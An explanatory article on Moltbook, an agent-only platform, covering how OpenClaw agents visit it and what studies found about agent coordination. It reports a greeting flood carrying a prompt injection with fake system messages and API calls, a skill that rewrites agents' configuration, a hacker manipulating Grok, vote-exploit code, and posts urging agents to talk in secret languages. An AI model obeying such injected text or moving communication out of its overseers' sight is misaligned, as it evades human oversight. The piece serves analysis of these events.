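# Coordination among AI agents on shared platforms, and how agent-only platforms are moderated

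## What is an agent-only platform, and how does an agent come to post on one?

An agent-only platform is an online service where AI agents post, comment and vote, while humans may only watch. An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses and carries out actions over many steps. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a message, an agent can open a mailbox, run a command on a computer, look at the result and pick the next command, even while its owner is asleep. The owner is the person who set up the agent, writes its instructions and is responsible for its account.

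Moltbook is the largest and most studied agent-only platform. It is a discussion site much like Reddit, and the US entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened it in late January 2026. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted 4,189,979 posts and 19,617,496 comments on it up to 6 October 2026, from 184,909 active agents. Thousands of people who did not know one another set up these agents for their own purposes, and nobody gave the agents a common task. That makes Moltbook a natural place to look for agents that plan together without a human asking them to. In the site's first days, people widely shared a post in which an agent urged others to invent an encrypted language for talking among themselves. Whether such a post amounts to a joint plan depends on how it came to be written and what the other agents did next.

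Two projects from 2023 preceded Moltbook. Joon Sung Park and colleagues filled a small simulated town, Smallville, with 25 agents, each with a written biography, a memory and a daily routine. They gave one agent the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agents passed the invitation around over two simulated days, and several turned up at the right hour. Chirper, which opened the same year, was a public website where people wrote a short description of a character and a language model posted as that character on a feed resembling Twitter's. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) warn against expecting Smallville's results on Moltbook. Designers of simulations like Smallville supply the agents' goals, memory and social context to draw out social behavior, while a Moltbook agent starts with much less.

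### OpenClaw and its timer

Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, a free, open-source assistant that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. He renamed it several times, and Moltbook takes its name from Moltbot, which the assistant was called for a few days in January. According to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026), OpenClaw runs on the owner's hardware, can read and manage files there, and connects to messaging apps such as Discord and Signal. The language model usually runs elsewhere, so OpenClaw sends text over the internet to a model such as Claude or DeepSeek and carries out the actions the model returns.

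Zerhoudi and colleagues divide the program into three parts. The gateway keeps the connections open and runs the tools. Skills are text files, each with instructions for one kind of task. The heartbeat is a timer that fires every 30 minutes by default and has the agent run through a checklist of recurring jobs.

The heartbeat makes a site like Moltbook possible. A language model does nothing between requests, so without a timer an agent would act only when its owner wrote to it. According to the current edition of *Heartbeat*, OpenClaw's documentation page on the feature, the program sends the heartbeat's text to the model as a scheduled user message. The model therefore receives it in the same form as a request from its owner, although the owner has typed nothing.

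### One agent's trip to Moltbook

Suppose the owner of an agent that sorts email decided, in the first days of February 2026, to let it join Moltbook. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, describes the procedure as of 30 January. The owner sent the agent one message, which linked to a file on Moltbook's server called skill.md and asked the agent to follow the instructions in it.

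Those instructions began with commands that copied the skill and its companion files, including heartbeat.md, to the owner's machine. Further commands used the site's API, the interface through which programs exchange data with a website, to register an account, read posts, write posts and comments, and open a new community. Registration took one API call and required no password or key. Moltbook returned a claim link, which the agent passed to its owner, who confirmed the claim by posting on X. Zerhoudi and colleagues, writing in April, also list an email check. The procedure ties an account to a person but does not establish that a language model writes the posts.

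Near the end of skill.md came the entry that turned a single visit into a habit. It directed the agent to add Moltbook to its own heartbeat checklist, with an interval of at least four hours between visits. On 5 February Moltbook cut the interval to 30 minutes, which raised the possible number of visits from six a day to 48. From then on the cycle ran like this:

1. OpenClaw's timer fired, and the program sent the model its checklist.
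2. At the Moltbook entry, the agent compared the current time with the stored time of its last visit. If the interval had not yet passed, it went on to the next job.
3. If the interval had passed, the agent downloaded heartbeat.md afresh from Moltbook's server.
4. It worked through that file step by step: it loaded the feed, perhaps commented on something, perhaps wrote a post of its own.
5. It stored the time of the visit, and nothing more happened until the next beat.

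Agents could vote from the start, but for the first month the checklist had no step for voting or for looking at replies to the agent's own posts. During that time, voting appeared only as general advice in skill.md. Moltbook added both steps around 1 March, when it replaced the eight-step checklist with a four-step one.

Because of the third step, an owner agreed only once, and after that the agent fetched whatever text Moltbook had put in the file that day. One edit on the server could change what many thousands of agents did within the hour, without any action by their owners. Willison saw at once that this was dangerous, because everyone running the skill had to hope that the site's owner stayed honest and that nobody broke into the server.

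An agent's posts often draw on its other work. In one of Willison's examples, an owner gave his agent remote control of his Android phone. The agent then described the setup in a post to m/todayilearned, with a title that began "TIL my human gave me hands" and a guide attached.

Accounts differ on how much an agent carries over from one visit to the next. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe Moltbook's agents as having no persistent memory across sessions, whereas De Marzo and colleagues say that context from earlier interactions helps shape a post. Both may be right, for different agents. By default, the heartbeat runs in the agent's main session, which includes its conversation history, but OpenClaw also offers a setting that starts every run with a blank history and costs much less. An agent on the default setting may still have its earlier comment in its history when it returns to a thread,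 while an agent on the cheaper setting has to find that comment again, on the site or in its files.

Zerhoudi and colleagues found no reward or token for participating, only encouragement in the agents' instruction files, such as the line "be the friend who shows up". They think the agents posted because language models tend to follow the text they are given, and these files included requests to post. If they are right, a busy feed is not evidence that agents seek one another's company.

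This is how the cycle worked in early 2026, the period most of the research data come from. An earlier edition of OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes a checklist that owners keep in a small file, HEARTBEAT.md, in the agent's workspace. The current software stores the checklist in the timer's settings. Its default prompt tells the model to stay silent when nothing needs attention and to leave recurring jobs to a separate scheduler.

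### Submolts, votes and karma

Moltbook's visual site is only for human visitors. As The Decoder's *Moltbook is a human-free Reddit clone* explains, the agents do everything through the API. The platform's design is close to Reddit's. Posts sit in topic-based communities called submolts, such as m/gaming, and any agent can open a new one. Other agents can vote a post up or down and comment on it or reply to comments, and the replies form a tree under each post. The votes give each post a score, which the feed can use to rank posts. They also add to the author's karma, a running total that stands for reputation. Agents can subscribe to submolts and follow other agents.

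Every new agent joins five submolts by default: m/announcements, m/general, m/introductions, m/todayilearned and m/blesstheirhearts. DW's *Moltbook explained* (2026) describes the last as a place for affectionate stories, mostly about the agents' owners. De Marzo and colleagues excluded all five when they measured how unevenly posts and subscribers were spread across communities, because these submolts get an audience by default, without agents choosing to join.

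### From launch to October 2026

Moltbook grew very fast in its first days, at least by its own counter. Willison saw 32,912 agents on the homepage on 30 January. The Decoder corrected the number in its opening sentence twice, from 35,000 to 150,000 and then to 1,146,946. These figures count registrations, and registering took almost no effort. De Marzo and colleagues found that the number of agents that had ever posted or commented was only about 12% of the 1.5 million that Moltbook then reported, and a database leak showed that about 17,000 people controlled those 1.5 million accounts. In June 2026 the homepage listed 2,895,874 registered agents, and humans had verified 206,839 of them.

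Counts of what agents posted are a better guide, though they too depend on who did the counting.

| Period | Agents | Posts | Comments | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 30 January | 32,912 registered | 3,130 | 22,046 | Willison, from the homepage |
| To 9 March | 120,811 that wrote posts | 1,312,238 | 6,706,016 | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
| To 6 October | 184,909 that posted or commented | 4,189,979 | 19,617,496 | De Marzo and colleagues |

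Activity peaked in February, first in comments and then in posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues recorded up to 2.2 million comments in a day between 4 and 6 February. A week later, agents wrote as many as 148,897 posts in a day, while comments fell below 10,000. De Marzo and colleagues counted about 124,000 agents active in some 3,400 submolts in a week at the height of the launch.

Meta announced on 10 March that it was buying Moltbook for an undisclosed sum. Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI research unit. OpenAI had hired Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, a month earlier. Judging by a statement quoted in The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, Meta was less interested in the agents' conversations than in the "always-on directory" through which they can find one another. The purchase also gave Meta the right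 to set the site's terms, and therefore a say in who is responsible for the agents.

By then the rush was nearly over. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) uses a dataset with 2.36 million posts and 174,458 agents for January to March alone, which is more than half of the posts and about 94% of the agents in the October totals. The two datasets may not match exactly, but it is clear that most agents joined early. The number of weekly active agents fell to less than a tenth of its peak, and by the autumn only a few tens of new agents appeared each day. In early October the site still received roughly 10,000 posts and several tens of thousands of comments a day, and active agents averaged more than five posts a week each.

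About half of the comments in De Marzo and colleagues' October total, some 10 million, were under just 33,578 posts that spam bots had flooded, and the researchers removed those posts before their analysis. The true number of posts is somewhat higher than the October total of 4.19 million, because their crawler caught only about 85% of new posts from June onward. Studies of Moltbook mostly cover its first two months, when the crowd was largest, the software newest and the spam heaviest.

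### Coordination, and what only looks like it

Coordination means that several agents adjust their actions to one another's. This definition is narrower than the everyday one and excludes much that looks like teamwork. Suppose it snows overnight and every household on a street is out shoveling by eight in the morning. They are not coordinating, because each is responding to the snow and would have come out even if the others had not.

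Agents can act alike without influencing each other if their behavior has a common cause. On Moltbook, agents may run on the same language model, they fetch the same instruction files, and one owner may run dozens of accounts. In the first 40 days, 63.4% of all posts went to m/general. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute this to the instruction files rather than to m/general's size attracting more posts. They collected 41 archived versions of the files, and every example of how to write a post used m/general as the destination.

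A pattern is emergent if it arises from the agents' interaction and no owner, platform or experimenter specified it. Coordination need not be emergent. If a landlord orders the tenants to clear the path in shifts, the tenants coordinate, since each shift depends on the one before, but the landlord made the plan. The Smallville party was partly emergent, since the spread of the invitation and the turnout came from the agents, but Park and colleagues supplied the idea of the party.

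Emergence is much harder to establish than coordination on Moltbook, because readers cannot rule out from a post alone that the agent's owner asked for it, and the evidence that would settle the question is on the owners' machines. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), a comparison of Moltbook with Reddit, treats each account as an observed agent because outsiders generally cannot learn its model, prompts, memory or tools. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) similarly describes the site as a valuable large-scale testbed whose public record gives only limited evidence of how far agents act on their own decisions.

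### The four steps of a scheme

A coordination scheme is a plan for several agents to act together. It can reach any of four steps, and the example of the street in the snow shows how they differ.

Suppose one neighbor sends a note to every household on the street, suggesting that they take turns clearing the path to the bus stop. The note is a proposal. Uptake happens when some of the others reply and sign up for dates, though many rotas get no further than a full list of names. If the people on the list clear the path on their days when it next snows, that is joint action. The scheme has persistence if it is still running in February, after the neighbor who proposed it has gone away for two weeks.

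Each step leaves a different kind of evidence on Moltbook. A proposal is easy to find because it is a post. Uptake is easy to overrate because an agent that writes an approving comment may only be completing the commenting step of its checklist, whereas a neighbor who signs a list has given something up. A reply that commits the agent to a particular act is stronger evidence than one that praises the idea. Evidence of joint action has to come from what the accounts then did, such as casting votes, moving money or delivering work. Some of this may happen outside the site, where researchers who read only posts and comments would miss it.

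De Marzo and colleagues found that the rate at which a post gathers comments falls roughly in inverse proportion to its age. A ten-hour-old post draws comments at about a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. Most posts get few new comments after the first few hours, so a scheme that exists only in its own thread will usually end the same day. To last longer, it needs something that brings agents back to it, such as a new post that renews the call, a note in an agent's memory, or an entry in the checklist the agent runs at each heartbeat.

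## How much of what agents post is their own doing?

Suppose a post appears on Moltbook under the name of the email-sorting agent. It may have come about in any of four ways:

- The owner wrote it and sent it to the site through the agent's account.
- A script sent it. A script is an ordinary program that runs fixed commands, with no language model choosing what to do, and it can repeat them thousands of times.
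- The owner told the agent to post about something in particular, such as a new app, and the language model found the words.
- The agent's heartbeat woke it, and it wrote the post with only its general configuration and the site's own text to go on.

Posts look the same to readers whether or not an agent wrote them on its own. In *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots*, Field (2026) quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a hacker who probed the site's security, as calling the origin of posts "close to impossible to measure", because they arrive through the API and nobody can see what produced them.

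Posing as an agent took little skill. Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?* mentions a Wired reporter who did this with ChatGPT's help. O'Reilly obtained a verified account in the name of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Grok answers people on X, so he tricked it into posting the code phrase that Moltbook used to verify accounts.

Prompting is harder to distinguish from general configuration. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) describes the files that an owner writes for an OpenClaw agent, chiefly SOUL.md, HEARTBEAT.md and MEMORY.md, which set its beliefs, tone, topics and posting rules. The report calls the result "delegated agency". An owner who asks for a curious and friendly agent leaves nearly every post to the model, but if the owner asks for a daily mention of a product, the model chooses little more than the phrasing. *On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026) quotes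 a stronger view from Cobus Greyling of the software firm Kore.ai, who said that "nothing happens without explicit human direction". This is true of setting up an agent but overstates human control over individual posts, since the heartbeat lets an agent write while its owner sleeps.

An agent may also pick up a theme that its owner never mentioned. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Moltbook* describes AI-Noon, an agent that reminds its owner of Islamic prayer times and began writing like a Muslim jurist. Another agent, Eudaemon_0, adopted the Islamic idea of *ikhlas*, or sincerity, from it and then brought the word up everywhere. If the post's reading is right, the theme came from AI-Noon's posts or messages, though the post also suggests that an app made by Eudaemon_0's owner may have kept the idea in the agent's prompt.

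Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the AI risk nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Fortune (2026) that Moltbook probably held a mix of human-written, AI-written and human-guided posts. Nobody has reliably counted how many there are of each.

### The open database

On 31 January, Gal Nagli and his colleagues at the cloud security company Wiz looked through the code that Moltbook's site sends to every visitor's browser. They found a key to the site's database within minutes, according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*. Such a key is harmless if the database has rules about which records a visitor may read or change, but Moltbook had set none.

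The key gave access to 1.5 million API tokens, which serve as the agents' passwords, along with 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Anyone who copied a token could post as that agent. Visitors could also rewrite existing posts without logging in, and Wiz altered one to prove it. Nagli's team contacted Moltbook's maintainer at 21:48 UTC, and Moltbook fixed the last vulnerability at 01:00 the next morning. Nobody has established who else had used the key before then, so the text, votes and karma from the site's first days are open to doubt.

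Even without the leak, people could pose as agents by sending one short request to the API. Moltbook did not limit registrations, so a simple loop could create millions of accounts. The database listed about 17,000 owners, and Wiz concluded that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The data do not fully support this conclusion, because Wiz had counted accounts and owners, and most registered accounts never posted anything.

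### Who wrote the "secret language" post?

The posts that most alarmed the public at the time urged agents to talk in ways that humans could not follow. There were several, and it is not always clear which one a press report refers to.

Stewart investigated the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Two "were linked to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps", as quoted in Live Science's *What is Moltbook?*, and the third showed a post that does not exist. Astral Codex Ten describes a similar case, in which the agent Eudaemon_0 campaigned for encrypted messaging between agents and preferred an app its own owner had made. The blog interprets this as the agent being too loyal to its owner, perhaps with some direct prompting.

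Business Today (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that a human pretending to be a bot wrote the post shared by Andrej Karpathy, a member of OpenAI's founding team. According to The Next Web, unnamed researchers confirmed that a person had used the database vulnerability to post under an agent's credentials.

Stewart's account is the best supported, because he said which screenshots he had checked and what he found about each. It may also apply to the post that Karpathy shared, since that post's complaint that agents "perform for a public audience" whenever they coordinate is close to Eudaemon_0's warnings about "humans watching the feed". The Next Web's version is possible, since the security hole was real, but Wiz did not report finding such a post, and O'Reilly told Field that he had not investigated who wrote the viral ones.

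Two of the three posts therefore had a commercial interest behind them. It is unknown whether the owners wrote the posts themselves, told their agents what to advertise, or only gave them an app and the general goal of helping it succeed. Only in the last case would the agent have contributed much to the idea.

### Telling agents from humans by the clock

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, tried to replace such detective work with a measurement that would cover thousands of accounts. An agent whose heartbeat wakes it every four hours should post at fairly even intervals. A human prompts an agent when they have time or something to say, which makes the intervals less even.

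The measure is the coefficient of variation of the gaps between an account's posts. To calculate it, list the gaps, take their mean, take their standard deviation (the typical distance of a gap from the mean), and divide the second number by the first:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation ÷ mean

Because of the division, an agent that posts every half hour and one that posts every six hours can score the same if their timing is equally regular.

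Two invented accounts each post five times in 16 hours. One posts at midnight, 4:00, 9:00, 13:00 and 16:00. The gaps between its posts are 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours, with a mean of 4. The squared distances from the mean are 0, 1, 0 and 1, which average 0.5. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.5, or 0.71 hours, and the coefficient of variation is 0.71 ÷ 4 = 0.18.

The other account posts at midnight, 0:30, 1:00, 2:00 and 16:00. Its gaps are 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours, which again average 4. The squared distances from that mean are 12.25, 12.25, 9 and 100, and they average 33.4. The standard deviation is therefore 5.78 hours and the coefficient is 1.44. Li would rate the first account as very regular and the second as irregular, although both posted equally often.

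Li collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 agents during the site's first two weeks, up to 10 February. Li used only posts in the calculation, because an agent may comment at odd times in response to others. Li also excluded gaps of less than one second between posts, because the posts were likely duplicates, and accounts with fewer than five posts. That left 9,838 accounts, or 17.6% of the total.

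| Coefficient of variation | Li's category | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Regular | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

Li reads the top two rows, 15.3% of the accounts, as autonomous, and the bottom two, 54.8%, as human-influenced.

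### Where the method goes wrong

Regular timing does not show that an agent chose what to say. A script that posts an advertisement every hour would score close to zero, and so would an agent whose owner has told it to praise a product at every heartbeat. Li acknowledges the problem of owner instructions, and also that the study had no posts of known origin to check the ratings against.

Uneven timing does not require a human either. The checklist lets an agent decide at each visit whether to post. Suppose it posts with the same probability *p* every time. The number of visits from one post to the next has a mean of 1/*p* and a standard deviation of √(1 − *p*)/*p*, so the coefficient is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts on one visit in four has a coefficient of 0.87, which is in the mixed band. It would have to post on more than three visits in four to get below 0.5.

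Events on the site also disrupted the agents' posting rhythm. The two weeks included a shutdown after the database leak, which Li says lasted 44 hours, and the method, as Li describes it, does not adjust for that gap. An agent that posted exactly every four hours, apart from one 44-hour silence, would have 71 gaps of 4 hours and one of 44. Its coefficient would be 1.03, so the method would class it as human-influenced despite its regular schedule. The switch to 30-minute visits on 5 February also changed the rhythm of agents that followed the site's schedule partway through the period.

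Zerhoudi and colleagues calculated the same statistic for the 100 most active agents that were still posting or commenting in early March, but drew the opposite conclusion. They rated 99 of them irregular and took this as a sign of automation, because the typical gap between actions was under four minutes. The busiest account performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. These accounts worked in bursts with long pauses between them, which raises the coefficient just as human habits do, so a high coefficient is also consistent with a script. The two sets of numbers are not directly comparable, because Zerhoudi and colleagues counted comments as well as posts.

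Li first looked for support in other signs of human involvement. In an earlier version, completed on 7 February, irregular accounts more often belonged to X users with no followers, and their posts contained more promotional language. Both links disappeared in the larger dataset. The shares of regular and irregular accounts also changed a great deal. In the earlier version, which required at least three posts instead of five and covered fewer days, 26.5% of accounts fell in the regular bands and 36.8% in the irregular ones. Part of the difference arises because three posts give only two gaps, which cannot produce a coefficient above 1.5.

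That leaves the shutdown as the main test. Moltbook reset every agent's token, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li found that 87.7% of the accounts posting in the first six hours after the restart were irregular, and took this to mean that human operators came back first while agents on timers stayed offline until their owners noticed. But Li also reports an unusually high share of regular accounts, 47.9%, for 3 to 6 February as a whole, and attributes this to agents on timers needing no reconnection and resuming before the humans did. These explanations contradict each other, so the restart cannot confirm the method. The timing of the shutdown is also uncertain. Li's start and end times are about 68 hours apart, and 10a Labs recorded posts more than three hours after the stated start.

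Li's percentages do describe how evenly accounts posted. They are not usable estimates of how many agents acted on their own.

### Tracing the famous themes

Li also looked for the origins of six themes that had made headlines. For each, Li listed keywords, found the earliest post or comment containing one, looked up the timing of the account that posted it, and compared how common the theme was before and after the shutdown.

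| Theme | Timing of the first account | Drop in the theme's share after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Likely human |
| Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed religion | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Likely human |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Likely human |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed | 7.2-fold | Likely human |
| "My human" as a name for the owner | Unclassified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
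| Secret languages | Unclassified | 1.6-fold | Mixed evidence |

Li concludes from this that no viral theme began with a clearly autonomous agent, and news reports repeated the claim. The result is weaker than it sounds because Li could classify only four of the six accounts that first posted these themes, and only 15.3% of all classified accounts were regular. Four accounts drawn at random would include no regular accounts about half the time.

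The earliest keyword match is also weak evidence of where a theme came from. The keyword list for consciousness included everyday words such as "existence" and "awareness", and the first match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li thought the post was too sophisticated for an agent to have written without human help, though language models write such posts easily.

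If a theme fell by more than half after the shutdown, Li counted that as a sign that humans had kept it going. But "my human" fell almost fourfold, and Li traces that phrase to skill.md, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. So a theme can fade without humans losing interest in it, for example because different agents are posting. After the restart, casual social posts became rarer, and promotional and technical posts became more common.

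The owner of the agent that founded Crustafarianism told people that it had happened "while I slept". Astral Codex Ten doubts that the religion kept going without human help. Both could be true, because the agent could have written the founding post overnight and a human could have helped later. The public record is not enough to settle either claim.

The phrase "my human" is the best-explained case of the six, because the text that prompted it is public. It also shows that the content of a post can come from the platform rather than from the agent or its owner. Such direct borrowing was uncommon, however, as only 2.46% of the posts matched a topic suggested in skill.md.

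Li also examined how long a human's influence lasts once other agents reply. Posts from irregular accounts averaged 119 words, and replies two levels down averaged 16. For regular accounts the figures were 67 and 38. Li fitted a curve to each decline and found that the human influence halved every 0.58 levels of reply. But the curves measure text length, which is weak evidence of whose idea the agents were discussing, and only 267 threads were deep enough to include.

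### How many agents does one person run?

Wiz divided 1.5 million registered agents by about 17,000 owners and arrived at 88 agents per person. Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost exactly one agent per person. Only eight of the 106,916 X handles they examined were linked to more than one agent profile. From this they inferred that Moltbook had no bot farms, meaning groups of accounts that one operator runs.

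The two counts cover different populations. Wiz counted every registration, and Nagli's own tests inflated the number. Fortune (2026) reports him saying that he could register a million agents, and The Daily Wire reports that he had registered about 500,000 of the 1.5 million. If the second figure is right, excluding his accounts lowers the average to about 59 agents per owner. Even then, a few people with very large fleets could produce that average while most owners run one agent.

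Zerhoudi and colleagues looked only at agents with a linked X account. An operator who wants many such agents can open many X accounts, and each will appear as a separate owner. In their data, 71.1% of the handles had a default picture and no biography, and the median number of followers was zero. Some of these accounts surely belong to people who joined X just to confirm their one agent, but others may not. Li found that 6.7% of 18,651 owner accounts had a handle made of exactly five letters and eight digits, a pattern typical of automated sign-ups.

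Agents' names also suggest fleets. In the data for the earlier version, Li found 6,823 agents, 31% of the total, in groups of three or more that shared a base name. Some of these groups may be coincidences, since many owners would think of putting "Gpt" in a name, but that is less likely for the 167 agents that share the base name coalition_node. One of them, Coalition_node_039, appears in Astral Codex Ten's survey among the agents that told others to stop philosophizing and build software. A reader who met several of these agents in a thread might have mistaken one operator's opinion for a consensus.

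The comments are the most direct evidence against the claim that there were no bot farms. Four accounts, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone, wrote 131,399 comments, 32.4% of those in Li's earlier data, nearly all of them on 5 February. At least two of the four commented on each of 877 posts, typically 12 seconds apart. Li attributes the accounts to a single controller, but their comments varied more than an ordinary account's, which could also mean several operators or deliberately varied prompts. Either way, independent agents are unlikely to have commented so close together by chance.

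The number of people behind Moltbook's agents therefore remains unknown. The figure of 88 is too high for a typical owner, and agents with different handles may have the same owner.

### The floods of 31 January

10a Labs collected 228,684 posts that about 39,500 accounts published between 28 January and 13 February. It found two campaigns that could be mistaken for a mass movement of agents, but both ran on 31 January from the same two accounts, Hackerclaw and thehackerman.

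One of them made 5,295 posts offering "Karma for Karma", with the slogans "AI Agents United" and "No more humans". It made a single post at 04:24 UTC, apparently as a test. It then made 199 posts within a minute at 15:49 and another 4,999 within a minute at 16:06, about one every 12 milliseconds. That evening it posted a last variant with a lobster emoji.

The other campaign, of 1,884 posts, opened with "Hello all! happy to be here". It reached 1,018 posts in one minute and continued in smaller bursts for more than three hours. The greeting came with a prompt injection, text written to make a language model treat it as an instruction. The injection imitated hidden system messages and included fake API calls for upvoting and following.

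10a Labs thinks one operator probably controlled both accounts and used a program to post through the API before Moltbook introduced its test for new posts in early February. Any coordination here was the operator's. The slogan could appear thousands of times without the two accounts responding to each other or any agent agreeing with it. Together the campaigns made up about 3% of the posts 10a Labs collected, enough to distort any count of how often agents called for unity against humans.

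Li's method works poorly on an attack like this. It discards gaps of less than a second, so it would ignore nearly all of the largest burst and rate the account on the few gaps that remained. Repeated wording and the number of posts per minute are far more reliable signs of such a flood.

The injected instructions could still have led other people's agents to act together by upvoting or following the same accounts. 10a Labs did not measure whether any agents obeyed the instructions.

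## What joint plans and institutions have agents proposed to one another?

The floods of 31 January came from two accounts, but other posts from the same week invited agents to join a church, become citizens of a republic, or think of themselves as a group with rights. None of these invitations had much to do with money. Some got much further beyond the first post than others.

### Crustafarianism

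Crustafarianism is a mock religion about lobsters, the animal in OpenClaw's branding. Its founding post, which Li dates to 29 January at 20:40 UTC, announced that the Church of Molt was open and that "63 Prophet seats remain". ForkLog reproduces an X post from the next day in which the founding agent's owner said the agent had designed the faith, built its website and written its theology overnight. The owner added, "i woke up to 43 prophets". It is uncertain how much the owner contributed, but the invitation was public and other agents could accept it.

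The doctrine bases religious beliefs on features of the software. According to Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) in *Agents in the Wild*, it has five tenets and a god called Lorb, describes consciousness as molting, and offers the hope of surviving through backups of the agent's SOUL.md file.

To join the Church of Molt, an agent must run a script that registers it and submits its first verse to the Great Book, the church's scripture, according to the church's page on ClawHub, a registry of OpenClaw skills. An early visitor to the church's website reported that the script for prophets also rewrote the agent's configuration and SOUL.md. ClawHub marks the skill as suspicious.

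By the church's own count, all 64 prophet seats filled. According to a later copy of the skill on Implexa, the church has more than 500 members and more than 600 verses. That is little more than one verse per member, so most members probably contributed only the verse that joining involves. The Great Book is only loosely a joint product, because an agent can add a verse without reading anyone else's. It is unclear how many separate owners the 500 members have.

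Zhang and colleagues counted only 153 posts and 51 subscribers in Moltbook's main Crustafarian submolt during the site's first nine days. These figures give little support to the church's membership count, but they do not disprove it, because an agent could join the church without posting about it.

Agents therefore took up Crustafarianism and acted on it together in a limited way, but it persisted less well. Li found that the theme's share of Moltbook's content fell from 0.51% before the shutdown to 0.18% after it. The website and the skill stayed online, but that doesn't show that agents were still taking part. Astral Codex Ten observed that Moltbook's agents were "much better at founding things than continuing them", and linked this to the fact that models of the time could complete only short tasks. Newer models may do better.

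### Republics and constitutions

There is less evidence that the drafted governments had members. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* includes the Claw Republic, which billed itself as the "first government & society of molts" and issued a manifesto. Blogger topherhunt's *72 hours of AI civilization* lists a constitutional republic with a drafted bill of rights among the things agents had produced within three days. This may be the same republic. The manifesto and bill of rights are proposals. The evidence doesn't show uptake, such as agents enrolling as citizens, or joint action, such as citizens obeying the result of a vote they had lost.

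MoltGov is a more elaborate plan, a government that an agent can install as a skill. As ClawKit describes it, new members start as Hatchlings, who can vote on proposals. After seven days and three vouches, a Hatchling becomes a Citizen and can also make proposals. Becoming a Senator takes 90 days, 25 vouches and an election victory. Only Senators can run for Consul, the office with executive powers and a veto.

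Moltbook opened in late January, so no agent could have become a Senator before late April. Few agents stayed that long. Of the 629 accounts that posted at regular intervals in Li's first round of data, 474 posted nothing in the following days. The MoltGov listing shows 3,453 stars and zero views, but these figures don't indicate how many agents enrolled.

Unlike these, the announcement of Moltspeak, a proposed language, presents the joint work as already done. *Autoreflection* (2026) cites the 31 January post, whose title calls Moltspeak "a language designed by six agents who argued about whether it should exist". If the title is accurate, the six agreed on a plan and carried it out before they published. But one agent could have invented the other five, and only their earlier messages to one another could rule that out.

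### Counting institutions by keyword

Zhang and colleagues make the broadest claim about institutions in *Agents in the Wild*, which ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, lists for 2026. They write that agents spontaneously developed governance, economies, tribal identities and organized religion within three to five days. The study uses a public Moltbook archive from 28 January to 5 February, with 27,269 agents, 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments.

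The researchers looked for institutions by searching these texts for keywords in ten categories. They found 99,952 mentions of governance, 81,219 of cooperation and 19,988 of religion. The governance count could include posts that mock a republic as well as posts that establish one. The eight categories in their main table add up to 496,840 mentions, more than the 483,065 posts and comments in the archive, which means many texts must have counted more than once.

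Repetition inflates the counts further. Just over half of the comments were exact copies of a template, and one text appeared 10,637 times. The four accounts that Li attributes to a single controller wrote 96,867 of the comments, or 28%, so any keyword in their output counted as if thousands of agents had raised the subject.

Zhang and colleagues also divide the nine days into phases. In the first two days, 47–67% of the content mentioned group identity, as agents introduced themselves. Talk of governance and economy rose on days three and four. In the phase from day five, which the researchers call a "stable society", governance was at 33%, economy at 37% and identity at 14%. But the population grew from 149 agents on 30 January to more than 27,000 on 5 February, and the last phase includes the shutdown and the comment flood of 5 February. New agents with different scripts could produce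 the same shift without any community maturing.

A better test of an institution is whether it lasts. Agents opened 50 submolts related to religion, but the same study found that 47.3% of all submolts died within an hour of their creation. One automated account, AmeliaBot, had reserved about 30% of all submolts. On their conference poster, Zhang and colleagues describe submolts as "declarations", which is a fair description of plans that never got past the proposal.

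The study's most quoted figure is its ratio of 21 pro-human posts to each anti-human one (13,644 to 646). The two categories together made up about a tenth of all posts. The topics suggested in skill.md may explain some of the friendliness, but the ratio is still hard to reconcile with the idea that agents are uniting against people.

Very high upvote counts cannot be read as support, because the voting system was easy to cheat. An anti-human post called "NUCLEAR WAR" received 730,718 upvotes, about 27 for every agent in the archive. In another post, an agent called CircuitDreamer published working code that exploited a flaw in the voting system by sending 50 votes at once.

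### Speaking for agents as a group

An agent can also speak for agents in general without founding anything. Topherhunt quotes an agent's comment on a manifesto for human extinction: "We speedran human civilization and arrived at revolutionary manifestos". *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (Cha and Kim, 2026) examines whether public events, such as a court ruling on AI, prompt such claims.

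They used posts from 19 April to 3 May, when Moltbook had 3,479 active authors. Keyword lists picked out posts that seemed to be about an outside event, and a language model discarded the false matches. A second model, Qwen3.5-397B, then looked for four features in each post:

- It identifies the writer with AI agents as a group.
- It claims that agents share a situation.
- It sets agents apart from others, such as humans or AI companies.
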